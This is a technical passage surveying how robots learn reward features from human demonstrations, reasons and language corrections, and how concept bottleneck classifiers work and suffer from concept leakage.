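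Adding reasons to comparisons clearly worked better than using comparisons alone, but smoothing did at least as well without needing them. Adding reasons to smoothing raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other, with almost no effect on the annotators' ratings. This may be partly because the reward doesn't have to depend on the reasons, even though the network has to be able to predict them. For example, the network could detect that a path has "safe clearance" and still base its reward on something else.

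*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) ties the reward more directly to the reason for each preference. Its method, ReCouPLe, takes reasons in ordinary language and trains the reward so that the stated reason accounts for the preference, which makes the reward rely less on spurious features. When conditions differed from the training data, ReCouPLe's rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods. In new tasks, the resulting behaviour scored up to twice as well.

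### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

In all these methods, the person explains a choice. A robot can also work out which feature it knows too little about and ask about that one. For example, someone guiding a robot arm across a desk may concentrate on keeping the mug level and let its distance from the laptop vary. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about that distance or just wasn't paying attention to it.

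In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues express this ambiguity by giving each feature its own β in the noisily rational model, so that P(τ) is proportional to exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(τ)). Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects what people demonstrate. A feature with a weight of zero and one with a large weight but no attention (βᵢ = 0) therefore produce the same demonstrations. The robot tries to resolve the ambiguity as follows:

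1. A language model removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.
2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares the results with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either attended to the feature or ignored it.
3. It names the features that people seem to have neglected, for example by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
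4. It learns the weights from both sets of demonstrations. The first set has little influence on the neglected features, and the second has little influence on the others.

In simulation, a demonstrator neglected one of four features in ten demonstrations and then provided up to five more. Targeted requests led to better rewards than requests about random features, whichever feature the demonstrator had neglected. When the demonstrator neglected two features, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

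Merker and colleagues then had 12 people give demonstrations by moving a real robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: without guidance, after showing the route it currently ranked best, or after naming the neglected feature. The robot's choices improved by 0.021 when it named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its route. These changes are fractions of the full range of rewards in the test set.

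These changes are small, and they depend on the weighting in step 4. Without it, the choices got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on. Their argument is reasonable, but the study doesn't establish how much the explanation itself improved the demonstrations. It also didn't test detection, because the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature.

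Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred this condition, five preferred to see the robot's route first, and two preferred no guidance. The explanation was also ambiguous. When the robot expressed uncertainty about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as they could.

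Asking for more demonstrations also requires the person to repeat what they just had trouble doing. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for preferences instead. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-covered features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then looks for the most informative pair of routes to ask about. The two routes tend to differ in the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns them.

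In simulation, this corrected starting point improved the average reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a method that chose its questions by the same rule but treated all the demonstrations as equally reliable. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study of 12 people, the corrected starting point and a sentence telling people which feature to focus on each significantly improved the reward, and combining them improved it further. The sentence also reduced the workload.

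The 12 participants reported far less physical demand than the 12 who had given demonstrations with similar explanations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard questionnaire). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but this difference was not significant. Since these were different people in different studies, the comparison gives only a rough idea of the effort saved.

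A wrong diagnosis can make the reward worse. If the robot flags a feature that the demonstrations had taught well, it discards a good weight and needs several answers to recover it. Focusing on one feature for too long is also harmful. In simulations with one neglected feature, telling people to focus on it helped over the first few questions, but then the reward deteriorated because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

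### Misleading answers

These questions work best if people can judge each feature separately. Peng and colleagues point out that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any preference about bounciness, colour or size.

Interactions between features cause a similar problem. Suppose the owner wants the arm to move fast with an empty mug and slowly with a full one. The two good combinations are worth 1 point each and the two bad ones 0. If the reward adds up separate scores for each feature, the good pair must have the same total as the bad pair, because each pair includes an empty mug, a full mug, a fast movement and a slow one. The true totals are 2 and 0, so no reward of this form fits. The owner also can't say which speed is better without knowing whether the mug is full. Calibrated features can represent this preference, because people judge the speed in a complete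 scene.

People who answer honestly can still mislead a program by leaving features out. Suppose route A beats route B by 2 points on distance, 1.5 on tilt and 1 on speed, and the owner mentions only distance because it matters most. Peng and colleagues' program would swap the routes' tilt and speed values and record that the owner still prefers A. But A would now be 2 points ahead on distance and 2.5 behind on the other two combined, so the owner would prefer B. Basu and colleagues' formula avoids this mistake because it assumes only that the named feature probably contributed most.

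People also tend not to mention features that are the same in both options. If both routes keep the mug level, hardly anyone will bring up tilt. Peng and colleagues' program swaps only the values that occur in the pair, so equal tilts do no harm. They also considered a bolder version that gives the unmentioned features any possible value. If tilt went unmentioned, that version would treat route A as better even with the mug upside down.

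Demonstrations that don't vary can also mislead the robot. If the books leave only one gap for the arm, every demonstration passes the laptop at the same distance. The robot may then infer that the person chose that distance deliberately and never ask about it.

A feature missing from the list distorts these answers, just as it distorts pushes and comparisons. An owner who prefers the high, distant route because it avoids the laptop may answer "height" if distance from the laptop isn't an option. The same can happen when people tick reasons from a fixed list.

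Filtering the list with a language model can remove features that matter to a particular person. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, the model judged what a typical person would consider necessary, and the irrelevant objects included a bowl. Someone who had just painted the bowl would want the arm to avoid it, but the robot would not ask about it. The variety of wishes in the calibrated-features study suggests that such exceptions are common.

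Allowing people to answer "none of these" would at least let the robot detect that a feature is missing. It could then ask for feature traces, or learn from when someone steps in. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* describes a robot that learns a new feature to explain why a user interrupted it, then changes its behaviour to account for that feature. In a study of 48 people, adding features this way improved the robot's performance on household tasks and reduced participants' reported workload. Owners can also describe the missing feature in words, if the robot can turn the description into something it can measure.

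## Turning language corrections into reward features

Anyone who hears "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" knows what to avoid and why. A robot also needs a way to calculate a feature, such as closeness to the laptop, from its measurements, and a weight for that feature. Several recent methods use a language model to find the feature and then set the weight from demonstrations. A sentence can name the right feature when demonstrations fit several equally well, as they often do. Few people could say whether the feature deserves a weight of −2 or −3, but demonstrations give some evidence about that.

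### Finding a feature by comparing routes

In an early version of this approach, the person didn't even have to say what was wrong. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released that year, to work out what a demonstration took into account and the robot's own route ignored. Their method, ALGAE, repeats five steps:

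1. The robot plans the best route it can with its current features and weights.
2. GPT-4o receives this route, the person's demonstration, a description of the scene and the list of known features. It proposes one missing feature that would explain the difference, such as distance to the laptop.
3. GPT-4o writes Python code that calculates the feature from the recorded positions.
4. Maximum entropy IRL sets new weights for the whole list.
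5. The robot plans again. If its new route is still too different from the demonstration, the cycle starts over.

Peng and colleagues scored each reward by the route it produced, from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. In three small grid worlds, ALGAE's rewards scored 0.99 or 1.00 even after the goal or the relevant object had moved. Rewards learned from the raw state scored between 0.44 and 0.62.

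On a simulated seven-joint arm carrying coffee, ALGAE scored at least 0.90 when the missing feature was distance from a laptop. It scored only 0.53 to 0.73 when the feature was height above the table, distance from a person or the cup's orientation. GPT-4o matched ALGAE on distance from a person when it wrote the whole reward, including the weights, without any demonstrations.

ALGAE also worked when tested on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, after three demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. When GPT-4o wrote the whole reward for these cluttered scenes, it tended to include the robot's position relative to every object. ALGAE's lead was larger in these tests than in simulation.

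In the simulations, step 5 compared the routes using the true features. A robot in a home would not have these, so a person would have to judge the route instead. ALGAE also never removes a feature. If GPT-4o proposes height above the table when the owner cares about the laptop, and the demonstrations fit both, IRL may put weight on the wrong one.

### Marking what the reward should ignore

A robot can also start with its full state and use language to rule out the irrelevant parts. In the *Masked IRL* simulations (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), the state has 19 numbers: the hand's position and rotation, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table. A neural network learns a reward from these numbers and the instruction, so one network can serve many preferences. GPT-4o reads the instruction and produces a relevance mask. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct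 mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop.

Training then minimises

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λL_mask(θ), where

L_mask(θ) = E[Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r_θ(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r_θ(s | ℓ)|].

L_IRL is the usual maximum entropy loss, which is low when the demonstrations are probable. In the masking loss, r_θ is the network's reward, ℓ is the instruction, and mⱼ is 1 if the j-th number in the state is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The program makes s⁽ʲ⁾ by adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to the j-th number of state s. The sums run over the states in a demonstration and the 19 numbers in each state, and E is the average over the demonstrations.

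Suppose the instruction concerns the laptop, and shifting the person's position lowers the network's reward for a state from 2.0 to 1.7. This adds 0.3 to the masking loss. With λ = 10, the value used in simulation, that adds 3 to the total loss. Shifting the laptop adds nothing, however much the reward changes. The penalty that Ross and colleagues used for classifiers works similarly but covers only tiny input changes, whereas these shifts can move an object across the table.

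Hwang and colleagues tested this on a robot arm handing over a mug. A simulated person could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where the person ignores all five. The comparison network, which received the instruction but not the mask, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to reach a similar accuracy. Masked IRL generalised well with as few as five demonstrations per preference.

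A simpler method, hard masking, sets every number marked irrelevant to zero. It worked well when the masks were correct but poorly when GPT-4o produced them, especially with more demonstrations. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, a hard mask removes it from every state, so the network can't learn to use it from any number of demonstrations. With the masking loss, the network can still use the position if this explains the demonstrations well enough to outweigh the penalty.

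For tests on a real arm, two experts moved the arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Masked IRL predicted which of two trajectories was better more often than the other methods, and random changes to irrelevant measurements affected its rewards less. Hwang and colleagues also used each learned reward to pick the best of the recorded test trajectories. The gap between the picks and the true best was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than with no masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. These tests show that the method works with imperfect human movements, but the robot was choosing among existing recordings, and the experts were demonstrating preferences they had been given.

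### Filling in what an instruction leaves out

People often say just "Stay away" and assume the listener knows from what. Hwang and colleagues used the demonstration to work out what the person meant. They gave GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, the instruction, the demonstrated route and the shortest route between the same two points. If the demonstration stays higher above the table than the shortest route does, but still passes over the laptop, "Stay away" probably refers to the table.

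They tested this with instructions that left out either the object, such as "Stay close", or the relation, such as "Table". Each instruction concerned a single preference about the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 42% of the time, since there were three possibilities for a missing object and two for a missing relation.

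The clarified instructions produced better masks. With ambiguous instructions, only 53% of the numbers that GPT-4o marked as relevant were relevant. This rose to 71% after clarification, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. Rewards trained with both clarification and masking predicted new preferences 21.4% better than rewards trained with neither. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because GPT-5 clarified the instructions five times and the researchers trained on the most accurate set.

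Clarification also depends on a demonstration that singles out one object. If the route avoids both the laptop and the person, GPT-5 may return an instruction about each, and both go into the training data even if the owner meant only one. The laptop surrounded by books would cause the same problem, because the arm moves away from the laptop and the table at the same time.

### Adding, generalising and removing features

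ALGAE only adds features, and Masked IRL only rules out parts of the state. FLEX, which *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduced in 2026, can do both, and can also widen a feature that is too specific. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee past a laptop, a phone and a wooden bowl, and the only object in its list of features is the bowl. When the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o edits the list in three steps:

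1. It checks whether the existing features already cover the correction. They don't, so it adds distance to the laptop and writes code to calculate it.
2. It infers the purpose of the correction, which is to protect electronics from liquid. The scene description lists properties of each object, and both the laptop and the phone are "electronic". GPT-4o therefore generalises the new feature to cover all electronic objects.
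3. It considers each feature in turn and masks those the task doesn't need. This removes the bowl.

The order ensures that a new feature also goes through the second and third steps. Demonstrations then set the weights through maximum entropy IRL.

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid with seven scenarios, one for each combination of the three operations. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The scenario that required all three operations began with distances to the goal and the fridge. The right edit was to add the stove, generalise it to heat sources so that it also covered a kettle, and remove the fridge.

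The table shows average scores on the same scale from 0 to 1. One comparison method started with a long list of features and could only remove features from it. Another asked GPT-4o for a complete new list in a single prompt.

| Edits required | FLEX | ALGAE (adds only) | Removes only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
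| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE and the removal method were bound to do poorly, because the researchers built most of the scenarios around edits that these methods can't make. The single prompt is a fairer comparison because it allowed any edit. It averaged 0.80 across the seven scenarios, compared with 0.99 for FLEX.

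In a separate test with 105 trials per operation, GPT-4o made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

### When corrections pile up

An owner will correct a robot many times, and an early correction can cause trouble later. The FLEX researchers built sequences of five corrections to test this on a simulated arm. The one for carrying coffee went as follows:

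1. Only the bowl is on the table. The owner wrongly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl."
2. A laptop appears, and the owner says "Don't spill on my laptop."
3. The bowl and the laptop now overlap, so the first correction pulls the coffee towards the laptop. The owner says "Wait, ignore the bowl now."
4. A phone lies against the laptop. A robot that avoids only the laptop also happens to avoid the phone, so the owner sees nothing wrong.
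5. The laptop is gone and the phone remains. A robot that knows only about laptops carries the coffee over the phone, and the owner has to object again.

Stage 4 shows why a robot's good behavior is weak evidence that it has the right features, since the robot's mistake appears only when the laptop and the phone are apart.

Other sequences involved a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well at every stage, probably because it generalises each new feature immediately. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated and their lists filled with spurious features.

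Twelve people then typed their own corrections. Each worked through a five-stage sequence separately with FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Between FLEX and the removal method, only the difference in understanding was significant (p = 0.031). FLEX was not significantly easier to use than either alternative.

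The participants saw the robot only in simulation, because some comparison methods made the arm move erratically. Afterwards, the researchers combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm. FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of each sequence, but nobody corrected a physical robot and watched it respond.

The study also gave participants both the preference to teach and the ideal route, so it tested how people phrase a correction but not whether they can work out what they want. It did not include the single prompt, which had the second-highest average in the grid tests.

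### "Even further"

Some corrections concern a feature's weight as well as the feature itself. If the robot already avoids the laptop and its owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the list needs no new feature. FLEX assumes that corrections contain no information about weights, so it ignores this part of the message, and the owner would have to give another demonstration.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let words change the weights directly. The person pushes the robot and speaks at the same time. GPT-4o first picks out the features that the sentence concerns, then suggests a change in each weight and gives its confidence. The program combines this with the push:

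new θᵢ = θᵢ + (σᵢ²ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1).

For feature i, ΔΦᵢ is how much the push changed the feature's total, and μᵢ is the change in weight that GPT-4o suggests. σᵢ² is small when GPT-4o is confident. Λᵢ is the weight's resistance to change. It is about 1 for features that the sentence concerns and about a million for the rest, so the weights of the rest hardly change.

Suppose a push changes distance from the laptop by 0.4 and GPT-4o suggests raising its weight by 2, the most the program allows for a push of this size. If GPT-4o's confidence is 0.9, σ² is about 0.01 and the weight rises by 1.98. At a confidence of 0.5, σ² is 1 and the weight rises by 1.2. At 0.1, σ² is about 80 and the weight rises by only 0.42, nearly the same as if the owner had pushed without speaking.

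In simulated driving, adding even a vague sentence to steering corrections reduced the error in the weights. The error was 0.51 with steering corrections alone, 0.28 with "Be careful." added, and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone." added instead. GPT-4o could interpret the vague sentence because it also received the effect of the steering on each feature, and it did much worse without that information.

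Real speech was messier when fifteen people corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while talking. Many said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the car's features directly. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". Combining speech and steering gave significantly more accurate weights than using steering alone (p = 0.040) or updating the weights from GPT-4o's suggestions alone (p = 0.015).

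A correction can also change a robot's movements directly, without going through a reward. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, used large control models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." GPT-5 mini converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds that small movement to those the control model produces.

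After researchers moved a real robot's base, adding a small movement raised its success at picking up and placing a new object from 2 out of 30 attempts to 24. But in simulation, the robot had the right target and moved the wrong amount in only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions. In most of the rest, it chose the wrong object or misread the instruction, which a small added movement can't fix.

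The robot also replays such a correction without learning from it. On one task, replaying the correction in all 50 attempts fixed five of the nine failures but turned eight of the 41 successes into failures. A reward feature takes more work to teach, but the robot can still use it when the laptop moves.

### Categories that are too wide, and unusual wishes

Generalising saves the owner from naming every object, but one correction rarely determines how broad the category should be. The laptop and the phone in the FLEX scenes are both "metal" and "electronic", so a robot that generalised to metal objects would pass stage 5 but then avoid the spoons. Even "electronic" can be too broad, such as when the owner wants the coffee placed on an electric mug warmer.

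In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) tested how well a language model can choose a category. GPT-4o first infers the purpose behind some demonstrations by comparing them with routes the person didn't prefer. It then decides whether the robot should treat each new object like one from the demonstrations. For example, if someone packs a paintbrush because they are collecting art supplies, the robot should also pack modelling clay but leave the toothbrush.

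Across more than 50 new objects, this method predicted people's simulated choices better than judging objects by appearance or by the similarity of their descriptions. It beat the next best method by 20% at packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% in two simpler tasks. But the purpose could also be to set aside painting supplies, in which case the clay should stay behind. Amin and colleagues warn that language models vary unpredictably in how broadly they describe a purpose, and their method has no way to abstain when its inference is uncertain. Asking the owner "Do you mean all art supplies?" would be an obvious safeguard.

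FLEX can remove a feature that matters to an owner with unusual wishes, as can the language-model filter that Merker and colleagues used. FLEX's prompts include the owner's earlier corrections, which should help, but its developers acknowledge that it still breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Peng and colleagues similarly say that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations agree with what the person wants.

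Vague wording is a bigger problem for FLEX than for Masked IRL. FLEX's prompts include the scene and the owner's words, but not the robot's route or a demonstration. If the owner says "Keep away from that", GPT-4o has to guess which object they mean from what people usually care about.

### Code that runs but measures the wrong thing

ALGAE and FLEX both rely on code that a language model writes, and that code may not calculate what the feature's name describes. The laptop feature from the first example is max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres. Code that uses the straight-line distance instead looks just as reasonable. But when the hand is 0.4 metres directly above the keyboard, the correct feature is 0.3, its highest value, while the faulty version gives 0, the same value as when the mug is far from the laptop. No weight on the faulty feature could stop the robot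 from carrying coffee over the laptop at that height.

Simple automatic checks miss this kind of error. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) tests whether generated reward code runs and returns output of the right shape and type. Both versions of the laptop feature would pass, as would code that read the wrong columns of the state. In FLEX's arm experiments, two neighbouring columns hold the hand's horizontal position and the next holds its height, so reading one column too far would replace a horizontal coordinate with height.

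The example code in FLEX's prompt averages the hand's closeness to all matching objects, which is questionable. If the hand is 0.1 metres from a laptop, the example's 0.4-metre margin gives a closeness of 0.3. Adding a phone at the far end of the table lowers the average to 0.15, which halves the penalty for passing over the laptop. Taking the highest value instead would avoid this. A person could catch such errors by looking at a map of the feature's values across the table, without reading any code.

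Language models can also write a whole reward function. *GRACE* (2025), for example, uses them to infer one as code from expert demonstrations. Results with newer models are mixed. *medR* (2026) tested rewards for choosing medical treatments written by several models, including GPT-5, and found that they performed consistently worse than those from its own more structured method. Choosing treatments is very different from controlling tabletop robots, but the FLEX grid tests also favoured several narrow questions over one broad request.

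Most of the evidence on editing features comes from GPT-4o, now an old model. ALGAE, FLEX, QuickLAP and GIFT all used it, and Masked IRL used GPT-5 only to clarify instructions. Current models would probably make fewer wrong edits and write better code, and the single prompt might then perform as well as FLEX.

Models may improve more slowly at judging amounts than at understanding what a task means. When GPT-5 mini replaced the person who watched the failed attempts and wrote corrections, it repaired none of the attempts in up to ten tries. Kwon and colleagues also cite tests in which the much newer GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and handled the meaning of tasks well, but misjudged lift heights, approach angles and the timing of corrections.

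## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

Rationales and labelled words influence which inputs a classifier relies on, but they don't restrict how it combines those inputs. A *concept bottleneck model* is more constrained because it first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "striped chest" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) adapted this old idea to modern neural networks. People can see the predicted concepts and correct them to get a new answer.

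### From image to concepts to answer

The model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x, such as a photo, into a value for each concept. The second, f, turns those values into the answer, y.

Suppose a model has to distinguish two North American birds, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow. A striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow, and a warm-coloured eyebrow suggests Le Conte's. Let f compute

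score = 3 × (striped chest) − 2 × (warm eyebrow) − 0.5,

and convert the score into a probability of "Savannah" with 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). For a badly lit photo of a Savannah sparrow, g gives 0.1 for the stripes and 0.2 for the eyebrow. The score is −0.6 and the probability 0.35, so the model wrongly answers "Le Conte's". A person who can see the stripes changes the first value to 1. The score rises to 2.1 and the probability to 0.89, which gives the right answer. The person doesn't need to know anything about sparrows, only what a stripe looks like.

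Training requires examples with labels for both the concepts, c, and the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept labels by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y). Separately, g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c).
- **Sequential:** g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns from g's predictions by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c)].

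The sums run over the training examples, L_Y measures the error in the answer, and L_C measures the total error in the concepts. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training that ignores the concepts. The sequential and joint methods let f adapt to g's typical mistakes. The independent method doesn't, but it prepares f better for the true concept values a person would enter.

### Birds and knee X-rays

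Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photos, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists consider, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint.

| Training | Typical error in X-ray grade | Wrong species | Wrong species after backgrounds changed |
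|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the X-rays, but it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error on the birds.

The last column comes from a separate experiment on spurious correlations. The researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, with one type of place for each species, and shuffled the pairings for the test. All robins might appear against the sky in training and on grass in the test. During training, the background identified the species perfectly, but it was a much poorer guide to any one concept, because many species share a feature such as a black wing and so it appears against many backgrounds. This made the bottleneck models more robust, though they still got about half the birds wrong. Koh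 and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and test.

They simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With birds, they had to correct several groups of attributes before accuracy rose substantially, partly because the program chose the groups at random. Independently trained models did best once all the concepts were correct. But in one joint X-ray model, with λ at only 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

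### Where the labelling work goes

On the X-rays, a sequential model with about a quarter of the data performed as well as the ordinary network with all of it. The smaller set still had more labels, about 58,700 (ten concepts and a grade for each of 5,335 X-rays) compared with 21,340 (one grade for each X-ray in the full training set). Radiologists assigned only some of the 58,700, because they didn't assess most concepts in patients without signs of arthritis, and the researchers filled in zeros for those. Koh and colleagues argue that the tradeoff makes sense in medicine, where new X-rays are expensive and a doctor who is already reading one can easily note a few more things.

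The bird dataset has 312 attributes per photo, or about 3.7 million yes/no labels. Each label came from one person with no special knowledge of birds, and people disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and dropped the rare attributes. This left 112 attributes for each of 200 species, or 22,400 labels, which is fewer than two per photo. Someone could have copied these from a field guide. Using one set of labels per class works only when members of the class share their attributes, and it ignores differences between males and females or between young and adult birds.

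In other cases, nearly all the labels are for concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model that uses six concepts to distinguish Savannah from Le Conte's sparrows. They trained it with 28,470 concept labels and 51 species-labelled photos.

### Corrections by real people

Bogani and colleagues then tested whether such models help people make decisions. Their two studies had 705 participants, who each classified ten sparrows or decided whether ten emails were fraudulent. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten.

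| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with showing the answer alone. The best results were only slightly above the model's own 80%.

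People changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, but there was no such gain on emails. The people who made changes may simply have been more attentive, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because attentiveness should have improved accuracy on emails too.

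They also had to pick sparrow photos in which all six concepts were visible, because the labels were assigned by species. A bird photographed from behind would still be labeled as having a striped chest, which would confuse anyone checking the model.

### Concepts specified in words

To avoid collecting concept labels, later methods describe each concept in words and let other AI models do the labelling. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) and its successors work roughly as follows:

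1. A language model lists visual features that would help to identify each class.
2. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, scores how well each description fits each training image.
3. A network learns to reproduce these scores.
4. A final layer learns to compute the class from a small number of them.

The original method gets its scores from CLIP, a model that measures the similarity between an image and a text. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever matches a description. VLG-CBM drops any concept that never gets a box. This excludes descriptions that no image can show, such as "loud music", which appeared in the earlier method's lists.

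These methods need no human concept labels, but automatic labels are often wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic labels with existing human ones. Each pair of figures in the table gives precision (how often a concept was present when the model reported it), then recall (the share of the concepts present that the model found).

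| Labelling model | Birds | Celebrity faces | Computer-drawn shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53% / 58% | 58% / 65% | 32% / 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97% / 90% | 56% / 54% | 18% / 64% |
| LLaVA | 92% / 66% | 69% / 67% | 13% / 13% |

Bad concept labels often had little effect on the final predictions. In one task, the model predicted a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. Bottlenecks with automatic labels had F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the one with human labels. But their concept accuracy scores were only 0.32 to 0.51, while the human-labelled bottleneck scored 0.75. On birds, the label-free method identified species better than VLG-CBM (0.68 against 0.60), even though its concepts were far less accurate (0.25 against 0.79).

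LLaVA and the other labelling models in these tests were small or are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using artificial images of objects such as a red striped square. They predicted each image's class from the learned concepts both with a trained final layer and with the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts.

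| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Answers correct, trained layer | Answers correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but for very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random labelling mistakes largely cancelled out, but systematic ones do not. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever there is water, the network learns that "boat" means water. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts in these artificial images. Because most concepts are absent from any one image, a network that nearly always answers "absent" can still get 85% of them right. This probably explains how its concepts were almost useless for predicting the answer with the true rule, where guessing would have been right about 3% of the time.

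### How concept leakage works

A trained final layer can get nearly perfect answers from such bad concepts because of *concept leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept's meaning. Suppose the only concept is "black wings", and two equally common species, A and B, both have black wings. The concept's true value is 1 for every bird, so a classifier that uses only the true value can't be right more than half the time.

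Now suppose g outputs 0.95 for every bird of species A and 0.85 for every bird of species B. Both values count as "yes", so the concept predictions are all correct. The final layer computes 20 × (black wings) − 18 and predicts species A if the result is positive. The result is 1 for species A and −1 for species B, so the model identifies every bird correctly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible use of the true concepts. In this example, leakage is 50 percentage points.

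Leakage can also make an accurate correction harmful. Someone sees that a bird of species B has black wings and changes the value for black wings from 0.85 to 1. The result rises from −1 to 2, so the model's correct answer becomes wrong. Something similar probably happened in the X-ray model with the very low λ, since its training gave the concepts' meaning so little weight.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage using data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Models that passed on graded concept values were still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the values to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected from guessing.

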